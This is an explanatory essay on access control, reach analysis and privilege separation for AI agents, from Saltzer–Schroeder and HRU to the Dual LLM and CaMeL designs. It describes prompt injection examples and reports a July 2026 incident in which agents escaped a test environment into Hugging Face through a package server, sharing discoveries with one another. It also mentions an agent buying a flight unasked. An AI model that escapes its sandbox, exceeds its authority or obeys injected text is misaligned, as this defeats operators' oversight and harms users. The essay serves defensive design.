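# Access controls and compartmentalisation for AI systems with network access

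## What is being separated: agents, permissions and boundaries

Access control determines which people and programs may use which data and operations. Compartmentalisation divides a system so that a failure in one part does not spread to the others. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind both in the 1970s, for machines that many users shared. Engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, log in to services and send data over a network.

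A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back to it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as models that work on a user's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the part of Codex, the company's programming agent, that coordinates the user, the model and the tools.

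### One request, step by step

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a service where programming teams keep their code and a numbered list of open problems, called issues. Suppose the agent works by running commands.

The harness joins the request to its standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. In this case the reply is a command that would post the comment, but nothing has changed on GitLab yet. The model could have refused instead. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, but training only makes refusal more likely and doesn't guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a checker correctly denies access 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the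 other 1 per cent.

Next the harness reads the proposed command. This is the earliest point at which a fixed rule can stop it. Whoever configured the harness may have forbidden the command, or may have required the harness to ask the user first. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes the second arrangement, in which the agent needs approval to edit files outside its working folder or to run commands that use the network.

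If the harness approves the command, it runs the command in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, usually a container or a virtual machine. The underlying operating system then applies its own rules about which files the command can open and which other programs it can start, regardless of the harness's approval.

To comment on GitLab, the command also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The person who issued the token decided, perhaps months earlier, what it allows. It might permit comments on one project, or everything the user can do. Somebody also decided where to keep it. *Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that places secrets only in the container that needs them, and never in the one whose process drives the model. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes running the harness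 and the sandbox separately, which keeps the credentials away from the code that the model writes.

The request then leaves the sandbox as egress (outgoing network traffic). A filter at the edge can drop it unless GitLab is on an allowlist of permitted destinations. Finally, GitLab checks the token and the rights of the account behind it, and either posts the comment or returns an error. GitLab may have no way to determine whether a person or a program sent a valid token. *Agyn* addresses this by giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and passing that identity down the chain of calls.

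Permission at one of these points does not carry over to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has a second agent review it and sends it to someone outside the organisation. Reading the records, passing them to an outside processing service and showing the draft to the reviewer each need a separate authorisation, and the final delivery has its own conditions on content, recipient and approval. The model's tool list shows which tools it can call, but the agent still needs authorisation to use a tool for a particular purpose.

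### Who may do what

Access control is the set of rules and checks that determine which principal may perform which operation on which object, and under what conditions. A principal is the person, program or agent on whose authority an action takes place. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary, calls the principal "the unit of accountability", meaning that if something goes wrong, the record should lead back to the principal.

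*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) set out the standard form for the rules, the access matrix. Each row stands for a holder of permissions, each column for something to protect, and each cell lists the permitted operations. An invented matrix for the GitLab team might look like this.

| | Source code | Issue list | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write | read, comment, close | read |
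| Coding agent | read, write | read, comment | none |
| Test runner | read | none | none |

The coding agent can comment on issue 745 but cannot close it. The test runner, a program that checks each change to the code, can read the code and nothing else.

Many agents have no row of their own in the table. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and which run with the full privileges of whoever starts them. This is equivalent to deleting the second row and letting the agent use the first, which gives it access to the customer database without anyone having decided that it should have it.

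The matrix also changes over time, and the power to change it is a permission too. Lampson's version has columns for the holders of permissions as well as for files, so one program can control another's row. Each right carries a "copy flag", and a program can pass on only the rights whose flag is set. Lampson added the flag because an untested subordinate program might otherwise give access away. The same problem arises when an AI agent starts other agents and hands them part of its work.

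### What a failure can reach

A matrix describes what should happen when every check works, while compartmentalisation is meant to keep a failure in one part from compromising the whole. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research efforts and 61 production systems, defines compartmentalisation as a policy that separates a program into two or more domains with different permissions, together with the enforcement of that policy at runtime. This definition covers only separation within a single program. For agents, a wider sense is more useful, in which a compartment is any set of components and data that a boundary should keep apart from the rest, whether the boundary runs between processes, machines or accounts.

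A system can have correct permissions but weak boundaries, or the reverse. Suppose that the coding agent, the test runner and the code that consults the matrix all run in one process. The checking code answers every request it receives correctly. But a flaw that gives an outsider control of the test runner also gives them the checking code and the memory holding the agent's token, so the matrix protects nothing even if every cell is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe this layout in local agents, where the parts that build the prompt, parse the reply, dispatch the tools and check permissions all hold the same rights over the host computer, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them. The opposite mistake is to put an agent in a well-built virtual machine and give it a token for the customer database. Even if the virtual machine is never breached, data can leave through the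 access that the token grants.

In what Lefeuvre and colleagues call the sandbox model, a boundary protects the rest of the system from one untrusted part, as when a container holds code that a model has just written. In their safebox model, it protects one trusted part, such as a store of credentials, from everything else. Under mutual distrust, it protects each side from the other, which suits two agents working for rival customers on the same machine. All three arrangements differ from what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, where neither information nor control can pass between compartments. A completely isolated agent could not post a comment, so useful compartments have openings, and much of the difficulty lies in checking what goes through them.

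### Five principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection, five of which apply directly to agents. The best known is least privilege, which holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

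An agent has no fixed job, so its developer can't list the permissions it will need in advance, as a phone app's developer can. Christodorescu and colleagues work out the minimum permissions for the comment on issue 745. The agent can open that issue and write in the comment box, but can access nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity, and that any wider access require explicit authorisation.

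Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. If the system saves time by reusing an earlier approval, it must update that approval when the permission changes. Agents make this rule harder to follow because their work can continue after its approval is no longer valid. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the user withdraws consent or the recipient's details change.

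Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This is meant to make mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a needed destination off an allowlist, the task fails and somebody complains, whereas if they leave a forbidden destination off a blocklist, the traffic flows and probably nobody notices. OpenAI follows this principle in Codex's default sandbox on a user's own computer, where network access stays off until the user turns it on.

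Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for one action, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can trigger it. For example, a rule might require a second engineer to approve an agent's code before release, as long as the agent cannot also supply the approval. The term is easily confused with privilege separation, which means dividing a program into parts with different permissions.

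The last of the five principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because each one could pass information between them. A store of downloaded software that serves a hundred sandboxes is such a mechanism, however well the sandboxes are otherwise isolated from each other. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, with a violation being a reason to look at the design again.

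### How a component comes to act against its owner's wishes

The most familiar cause is an outsider exploiting a flaw in the software. Harnesses have bugs like any other program. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 publicly disclosed security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw alone. The weaknesses they discuss include a permission check that runs after the action it should have prevented, and a parser that executes text it should only have read. Such faults would do limited harm in most programs, but in a harness they can give an attacker access to a command line and the user's stored passwords.

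Prompt injection, which needs no such bug, is text in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The brief calls the attack direct when a user types the hostile text and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, document or tool result. In its example, a user asks only for help with email, but a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them.

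Agents constantly have reason to follow what they read, so forbidding it is not simple. For example, an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise issue 745, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both, which is a better answer than the user requested. A sentence planted in the issue could redirect the agent by the same mechanism. They distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current systems have poor means of establishing where text came from.

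Sometimes, without any attacker involved, a model pursues its assigned task in a way that nobody authorised. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control framework for agents, gives the mild example of an agent that is asked to find a good flight and buys one. A much more serious case is the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents went from a test environment into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

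### Why one set of boundaries serves for all three

When an egress filter receives a request to send a file to an unknown address, it has no access to the request's history and doesn't need it. A stolen harness, a hijacked model and an overeager model can all produce the same bytes, and a rule that blocks those bytes works regardless of the cause. An architect can therefore treat every such component as compromised and consider only what it could do. *AC4A* treats the agent as untrusted whatever its origin or intent, and the Singapore guidance groups "compromised or misbehaving agents" together.

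*Agentao* (2026), which describes another harness, treats the language model as an unreliable decision-maker that may misunderstand a policy or choose an unsafe action, but explicitly not as a malicious party. That may be a fairer description of most models most of the time, but it is a riskier basis for design than assuming malice. A capable model that is refused an action may try another way to finish the task, and in doing so it searches the boundary for gaps, whether or not anyone intended harm.

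The first difference between these cases is which checks still work. When an outsider takes over the harness, the harness's own rules can no longer be relied on, and *Agentao* explicitly offers no defence once the host system is compromised. After a prompt injection, or when a model strays, the harness still runs as its programmers wrote it and can still block actions. Checks in the operating system, at the network's edge and in the remote service are outside the harness, so they can work in every case.

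Repair differs too, because programmers can find and patch a software flaw, but no comparable patch removes a model's readiness to follow text. The rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote to find flaws in agent software flagged 66.8 per cent of a held-out set of known OpenClaw flaws in one analysis program and 75.1 per cent in another, compared with 21.7 and 13.8 per cent for the standard rules. On live code, however, their rules raised so many alarms that people had to sort through them by hand. For models, filtering hostile text helps against injection but does nothing about the agent that bought the flight, since it read nothing hostile.

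*AC4A* acknowledges that access control can ensure an action is permitted, but not that it is correct. For example, an agent with permission to comment on issue 745 can say that the work is finished when it is not.

### Why agents have so much access

Agents need access to be useful, so the simplest safeguard, giving them very little, also limits what they can do. A user states a goal, and the agent often discovers only partway through which files or services it needs, so a list of permissions fixed at the start will be too short for some tasks and too long for others. Christodorescu and colleagues see a direct conflict between giving agents more access to improve performance and giving them less for safety. The cautious way to change permissions between tasks is to clear the agent's working context and derive a new policy, but this discards what the agent has learned.

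Frontier Model Forum gives everyday examples of the drawbacks of restricting an agent's permissions. An email agent that processes only messages from trusted senders is harder to hijack, but it will also ignore new customers. Granting each permission just before use and revoking it straight afterwards is poorly suited to a job such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. If the agent asks the user each time, people tire of the questions and click through them, so the agent keeps its access with only the appearance of oversight.

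## Reach: what a component can affect through other components

A component can often affect things it has no permission to touch by using another component that has more permissions. Its direct access is what it can use without going through anything else. Its transitive reach also includes everything it can affect through other components that it can use or take over.

A directed graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows, makes the definition exact. Each point, or node, is a component. An arrow runs from A to B if A can use B, or could take B over and make it carry out A's instructions. The reach of A is the set of nodes that can be reached by following arrows from A. Computing it means listing every node that A points to, adding every node that those point to, and repeating the second step until it adds nothing new.

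Using a component gives less power than taking it over. A program that can only use a log store can add lines to it but can't make it do anything else. The program can reach other components through the store only if the store forwards requests or has a flaw that lets the program take it over. Following every connection, whether or not these conditions hold, gives the worst-case reach.

### An example with six nodes

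Suppose a company runs an agent's code in a sandbox. The sandbox installs software from a package server, which fetches it from public collections called registries. The company also has a log store, a secrets store for passwords and keys, and a control panel for its cloud account. These five components and the internet are the nodes of a graph with the following arrows.

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
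| Sandbox | Package server | installs software from it |
| Sandbox | Log store | writes its output there |
| Sandbox | Internet | has a direct connection |
| Package server | Internet | fetches new packages |
| Secrets store | Cloud control panel | holds an administrator's key |
| Cloud control panel | All other nodes | can change network rules and replace machines |

The first round from the sandbox adds the package server, the log store and the internet. The second round adds nothing, so the sandbox reaches three nodes. It cannot reach the secrets store or the control panel.

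Now the company deletes the arrow from the sandbox to the internet. The first round gives only the package server and the log store, but the second adds the internet through the package server. The sandbox still reaches the same three nodes, and will as long as the package server keeps its internet connection.

With the sandbox's direct internet connection already gone, removing the package server's internet connection limits the sandbox's reach to the package server and the log store. Somebody must then bring in new packages another way. A milder measure is to let the server contact only the registries it needs, though a registry that accepts public uploads still leaves the sandbox a route to the internet.

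Some months later, an engineer lets the package server read a registry password from the secrets store, but the permission covers everything in the store. This adds one arrow, which creates a path from the sandbox through the package server and the secrets store to the control panel, which can open a new route to the internet.

| Arrows deleted | Sandbox's reach before the engineer's change | Sandbox's reach after it |
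|---|---|---|
| None | package server, log store, internet | all five other nodes |
| Sandbox to internet | package server, log store, internet | all five other nodes |
| Sandbox to internet, package server to internet | package server, log store | all five other nodes |
| Sandbox to internet, sandbox to package server | log store | log store |

A deletion that once worked may later become useless even though nobody has reversed it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach warns of gaps that arise this way from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

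### Blast radius

The blast radius of a compromise is everything it can affect before a further authorisation check stops it. It is smaller than reach when a path includes a check that the attacker cannot pass. If the control panel accepts changes only after a second engineer confirms them with a physical key, an attacker with a stolen password could log in but not change anything, so the new route to the internet would stay closed.

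Blast radius also differs from a component's list of permissions. After the company's two deletions, the sandbox has permission to download packages and write logs. The engineer's change adds nothing to that list, but it increases the sandbox's worst-case blast radius from two nodes to five, so an auditor who read only the sandbox's permissions would miss the increase.

Permissions can still give a useful bound on what an agent may do with its own authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that delegate work to other agents, defines the maximal blast radius of an agent *p* as

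R(S(*p*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max(*p*) − β_consumed(*p*)}

The first part is the set of resources within the agent's granted scope. The second keeps only those whose damage score fits within the agent's remaining budget. Each score is a number between 0 and 1, fixed at deployment. For example, an agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has used 0.3 may still act on a resource scored 0.1, but not on one scored 0.4. *Bounded Agents* proves that the resulting set never grows as one agent delegates to the next, because neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow. The proof covers only delegated authority, so it does not apply when an agent takes over the package server and acts with the server's own authority.

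In practice, an agent often has access as broad as its creator's. The corporate governance staff in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worry that compromising one such agent compromises everything its creator can use, and that an outside agent may connect a company's agent to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the primary data and its backups, and points out that a warning in the prompt does not reduce what an agent is able to do.

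### "This workload has no internet access, so it is isolated"

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The workload has no direct connection to the internet.
2. A workload with no direct connection to the internet cannot exchange data with it.
3. A workload that cannot exchange data with the internet is isolated from it.
4. Therefore, the workload is isolated from the internet.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An engineer can check the first premise against the network settings, and the third only defines "isolated". The second is false because it treats direct access as if it were reach. The workloads in the July 2026 breach had no direct internet access, and OpenAI concluded that this restriction "proved insufficient" when workloads could exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led outside.

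The argument works if we replace the first two premises with a stronger one, that no path of any length leads from the workload to the internet. This is much harder to establish, because someone must examine every service the workload can contact, then every service those can contact, and so on. Even then, the workload is isolated only from the internet. In the six-node example, a sandbox with no path to the internet could still damage a package server that other sandboxes depend on.

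### What an allowlist entry grants

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains why a workload may be able to reach more than the services on its allowlist. People who write allowlists usually ask what data could leave through each entry. But a listed service is also a program with its own flaws and connections, so a workload that takes it over can reach everything the service can.

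Suppose that the sandbox's allowlist has a single entry, the package server. The sandbox can obtain only packages as long as the server does nothing but hand them out. If the sandbox can take over the server, however, it can reach everything the server can, including destinations that the allowlist's author deliberately left out. Even partial control of the server can be enough to reach those destinations. In a server-side request forgery, a caller tricks a server into sending requests that the caller could not send itself, and so uses the server's network connection without controlling the rest of the server.

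The length of an allowlist is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is. Twenty entries for machines with no outgoing connections may be safer than one entry for a server that can contact the whole internet. GitLab recommends limiting the package server's outgoing connections and blocking administrative functions that ordinary clients don't need. It also advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it were exposed to the internet. The argument follows from the definition of reach, so it doesn't depend on the authority of GitLab, which sells software to development teams and has an interest in the subject.

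### Why reach is hard to compute

A computer can quickly find the reach of a node in a fixed graph with every arrow drawn in. The hard part is getting the arrows right. Documentation records what a component is supposed to use, but seldom what the component could do with a general-purpose tool, and it can't record a takeover that depends on an undiscovered flaw.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, measured part of this gap by planting eight holes in a trading application, each letting part of the program reach something it should not. A check that followed every chain of calls through the code found all eight, while the existing check, which searched the text for forbidden names, found two. He also listed a coding agent's tools and considered ten effects the agent could have, such as changing a file. Removing every tool named for an effect still left five of the ten possible,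 because the agent also had a command line. Takashita built the systems and planted the holes himself, so the figures illustrate the kind of mistake but don't show how common it is elsewhere.

Arrows may also exist only some of the time, as when an administrator opens a connection for maintenance. Takashita gives an example with four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, where a defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even steps the links are 0–1 and 2–3, and at odd steps they are 0–2 and 1–3. A defender who inspects the network at an even step sees no link between the two halves and blocks nothing, but a message can still cross by going from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next. In a version with 16,384 nodes, a defender would see no crossing link at 93 per cent of moments, although 8,192 links need blocking. Takashita took this wiring pattern from his earlier work on making language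 models cheaper to run. He found that snapshots of the real internet missed a much smaller share of crossing links. In historical records of connections between the networks that make up the internet, a single snapshot missed at most about half of the crossing links that appeared over two years, after allowing for growth.

### Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result

A complete list of current permissions doesn't show which ones could exist later, because some permissions let their holders create or grant other permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could determine in advance where a right might end up.

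"Protection in Operating Systems" starts from Lampson's access matrix and calls each holder of rights a subject. A system has a fixed list of commands that change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it performs a series of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one example, a command checks that someone owns a file and then enters "read" in a friend's cell for that file.

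A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, of any length, produces a leak. Owners share files on purpose, so not every leak is harmful. Asking whether a matrix is safe is therefore useful only after the analyst has set aside the subjects whom the owner trusts.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each cell is represented by a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The rights a subject holds over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell,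 the machine's internal state. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine enters its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper. One was in a proof about a restricted class of systems, and the other was in the step from a leak anywhere in the matrix to a leak of rights over one particular object. With that step corrected, the question of whether rights over a particular object can leak is also undecidable.

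The theorem means that no single program can certify every access-control system. There is even one system, with a fixed list of commands, for which no algorithm can separate all the safe starting matrices from the unsafe ones. A company may still be able to prove its own arrangement safe. Harrison and colleagues expected designers to work on restricted or individual cases. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic.

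A real computer can hold only a finite number of subjects and objects, so the question is decidable in principle. Answering it is still PSPACE-complete even without commands for creating subjects or objects, which probably means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the matrix.

Many ordinary systems are simpler than the theorem's worst case. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable in systems where owners decide who may use their files. They give an algorithm that decides safety for one early scheme of this kind in time cubic in the size of its input.

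They also correct how the 1976 paper handles trusted subjects, which it deletes from the matrix before the test. Even if a trusted subject never starts a leak, others can use it as an intermediary. For example, if an analyst trusts the package server and therefore removes it from the graph, the analysis will miss the path from the sandbox to the internet that still exists in the real system.

### The take-grant model

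Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that a more restricted model makes the question tractable. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents the model as a response to the undecidability result. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called take and grant. Instead of letting each designer invent commands, it allows only four rules, which active nodes can apply:

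- Take: if A has the take right over B, A can acquire any right that B holds over C.
- Grant: if A has the grant right over B, A can give B any right that A holds over C.
- Create: A can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: A can delete its own rights over another node.

In the six-node example, the sandbox's ability to take over the package server can be modelled as a take right. After the engineer's change, the server can read the secrets store, so one use of the take rule gives the sandbox the same right.

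When every node is active, A can obtain a right over C if some node already holds that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects A to the holder. The arrows can point either way, because two cooperating nodes can pass rights backwards along an arrow. If the graph also contains passive nodes, such as files, the arrows must meet further conditions on direction. In both cases, an algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the create rule can add nodes without limit.

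The take-grant model is tractable because its rules are fixed and simple. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that if commands in the access-matrix model can only add rights, subjects and objects, safety is still undecidable when a command may test for two rights at once, but decidable when it may test for only one. The rules that make take-grant fast to analyse are also coarse. A node that can grant rights to another can pass on any right it holds, so the model can't express Lampson's copy flag, which lets a program pass on some rights but not others.

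Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which a node obtains a right without any original holder granting it, and a way to find the smallest number of active nodes that must take part. This number matters for agents because preventing two of them from communicating can block a path that requires both, but not one that a single agent can use alone. The thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that the model, with some extensions, can be used to find security flaws in existing systems.

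Neither result accounts for new software flaws. Bishop calls a model safe if no sequence of its rules leads to a forbidden transfer, and a real system secure only if its model is safe and the system implements the model correctly. A software flaw is an error in the implementation, so it can allow a transfer that the model forbids. A correct safety proof may therefore stop applying to the real system as soon as someone finds a flaw. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that, after the July breach, the release notes for the package server's software listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Any of them could have allowed a transfer that was missing from a diagram drawn in June.

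### Does the worst case overstate the risk?

An analyst can allow for unknown flaws by drawing a takeover arrow to every service that accepts input from the sandbox. One objection is that almost everything then counts as reachable. Most of these arrows need an exploit (a working method of using a flaw) that nobody has, and a path may need several. If three takeovers each had a 1 in 100 chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing the whole path would be one in a million. A security team that treated this path like an open connection would waste effort better spent on likelier paths. OpenAI also reported a failed attempt on 8 May 2026, in which an agent tried to make the package server fetch outside material for it.

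By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same type of attack, partly by using information that agents had left for one another on the server. An arrow that had been only a possibility became usable in less than three weeks, although the sandbox's permission to contact the server had not changed. The low probability in the objection applies to a single attempt, and agents can make many. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be above 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. The chance can be higher than this calculation suggests if agents share discoveries, and it is zero if there is no flaw to exploit.

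The objection is therefore right that arrows differ in likelihood, but that is a weak reason to leave out the unlikely ones. A team can compute reach twice, first with only the connections and flaws it knows about, then with every plausible takeover. The first result helps the team decide what to repair first. The second is the better guide when the workload is an agent that can search for new flaws, and when the path ends at a node the agent must never control.

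## Privilege separation: dividing a program or an agent into parts with different rights

Privilege separation limits what an attacker gains by taking over part of a program. The parts run as separate processes with different permissions, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one part controls only that part. The attacker can affect anything else only through requests that the other parts accept.

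### The two halves of OpenSSH

OpenSSH, free software for logging in to a computer over a network, is a well-documented example. Its server accepts connections from strangers, but throughout each session it also needs superuser rights, which give complete control of the machine. It needs these rights, for example, to prove the machine's identity with its private key and to create a terminal for each user who logs in. A single process used to do all of this, so a bug in the code that read network traffic could give control of the whole machine to someone who had not logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* how they divided that process in two.

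When a connection arrives, a privileged process, the monitor, starts a child process that gives up its rights. The child runs under a user identity that nothing else uses, and the only folder it can access is empty and read-only. It handles all the network traffic, and when it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. To check a password, the child forwards it, and the monitor reports only whether it is correct. To prove the machine's identity, the child sends a short fingerprint of the values exchanged so far, and the monitor returns a signature, so the private key never enters the child's memory.

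The monitor has a fixed table of requests it will accept, and the valid entries change as the login proceeds. At first the child may request only encryption parameters and a signature. After the key exchange, it may request only a check that a user name is valid, and after that it may submit a password or other proof. If the child sends a request that is not valid at that stage, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login the child exits, and the monitor starts a new one with the user's own rights, so someone who takes over the new child can do only what that user already could.

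Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH by changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. Two thirds of the code, counting libraries, then ran without special rights, and a typical login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. They also checked past flaws against the new design. An integer overflow in the packet-handling code had let remote attackers become superuser, and a memory error in a compression library might have done the same, but both pieces of code now ran in the child process, without special rights. The design also confined a serious flaw in the login code that was unknown when they built it. According to OpenSSH's documentation, the separation is now mandatory.

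The design depends on three conditions, one of which is a narrow interface between the two processes. An attacker who controls the child can still send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor, so somebody has to check carefully how the monitor handles every request. This is practical only if the monitor accepts only a few types of request.

Programmers also know the control flow in advance. Every login passes through the same stages, so the monitor can reject a request that comes out of order. Provos and colleagues point out that an ordinary sandbox around the whole server could not do this, because it has no record of whether a user has authenticated, so it must allow everything an authenticated user might do.

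Finally, the privileged part is small enough for people to inspect. It has about 8,400 lines of code including its libraries, and 900 of those are the monitor itself.

### Why agents seem to resist division

Agents appear to fail all three conditions, which suggests the following argument.

1. One model performs every role in an agent. It reads incoming material, decides what to do and writes the tool calls.
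2. The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so anything it reads can change what it does.
3. Nobody knows which permissions a task needs until the agent is partway through it.
4. Privilege separation requires a part that reads untrusted input without holding the rights to act on it, and a list of permitted requests that exists before the input arrives.
5. Therefore, privilege separation cannot work for agents.

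Premise 1 describes how developers usually build agents, but agents can be built differently. A harness can call a model twice, in separate conversations, and offer tools in only one of them. The two calls then have different rights even if they use the same model, just as OpenSSH's monitor and child do even though they come from the same program.

Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, which is ordinary code, a model in the privileged role does not behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on such a model to building on memory protection that works only with some probability. They think provable defences may be impossible on that basis, and recommend that designers correct the model's decisions with information from deterministic sources.

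Premise 2 is true of any single call to a model. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known way to reliably make a model obey one category of text while safely processing another. But the harness determines which text goes into which call, so it can keep a stranger's email out of the conversation in which the model plans. This only partly solves the problem, because agents are often supposed to learn what to do from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. Browsers check where each script came from and restrict what it can access, but agents have no equally firm way to do either.

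The third premise is too broad. A request such as the GitLab comment determines nearly all the permissions before the agent reads any untrusted text. The premise holds for a request such as "deal with whatever Julia asks for in her email", where the necessary actions depend on the email.

The conclusion is therefore too strong. Developers can divide an agent if they give up, or handle separately, the tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. The designs below differ mainly in how they separate those tasks from the rest and how much less the agent can do as a result.

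### A model that reads and a model that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out actions and passes values between the models.

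Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then tells the controller to pass VAR1 to the quarantined model for summarising, store the summary as VAR2, and display VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the names VAR1 and VAR2, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot influence it. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only write a bad summary.

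The pattern has an exception for output that the controller can verify. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several such restrictions to ten example applications. In one of its patterns, which Willison summarises, an agent must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. A hostile file can make its own sub-agent answer wrongly, but a yes or no cannot carry a new instruction.

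Willison himself called the dual-model design "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A hostile email could also produce a message that persuades the user to copy private data into a website.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) identifies a further weakness. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never sees the value, then sends the document there. The steps stay the same, and the attacker changes only a value that one of them uses.

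### One task through CaMeL

The system that Debenedetti and colleagues built in response, CaMeL, retains the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter that runs a program line by line. The privileged model writes that program before anything untrusted arrives. For the request "send Bob the file he names in his last email", a simplified version might be:

```
address  = look_up_contact("Bob")
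email    = get_last_email(sender=address)
filename = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does he want?", email)
document = get_file(filename)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The steps are as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the five lines.
2. The interpreter looks up Bob's address in the user's contacts and fetches the email. It tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
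3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a file name. The interpreter records that this name was derived from the email, and so from an outsider's text.
4. The interpreter fetches the file, which has tags of its own.
5. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. The rule might require that the user knows the recipient and that the recipient may read the attachment. If the check fails, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

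An attacker who wrote the email could include an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger. The instruction would have no effect, however persuasive it was, because no line of the program forwards messages and the quarantined model has no tools.

If the email instead names the company's salary file, the program runs exactly as written and fetches that file. Only the rule in step 5 can then stop the message. The interpreter blocks it if the file's tags exclude Bob. If Bob has permission to read the file, the message goes out, although the user never meant to send him that file. CaMeL's fixed plan blocks new actions, and its rules on data limit what an attacker can do by changing the values that existing actions use.

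### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

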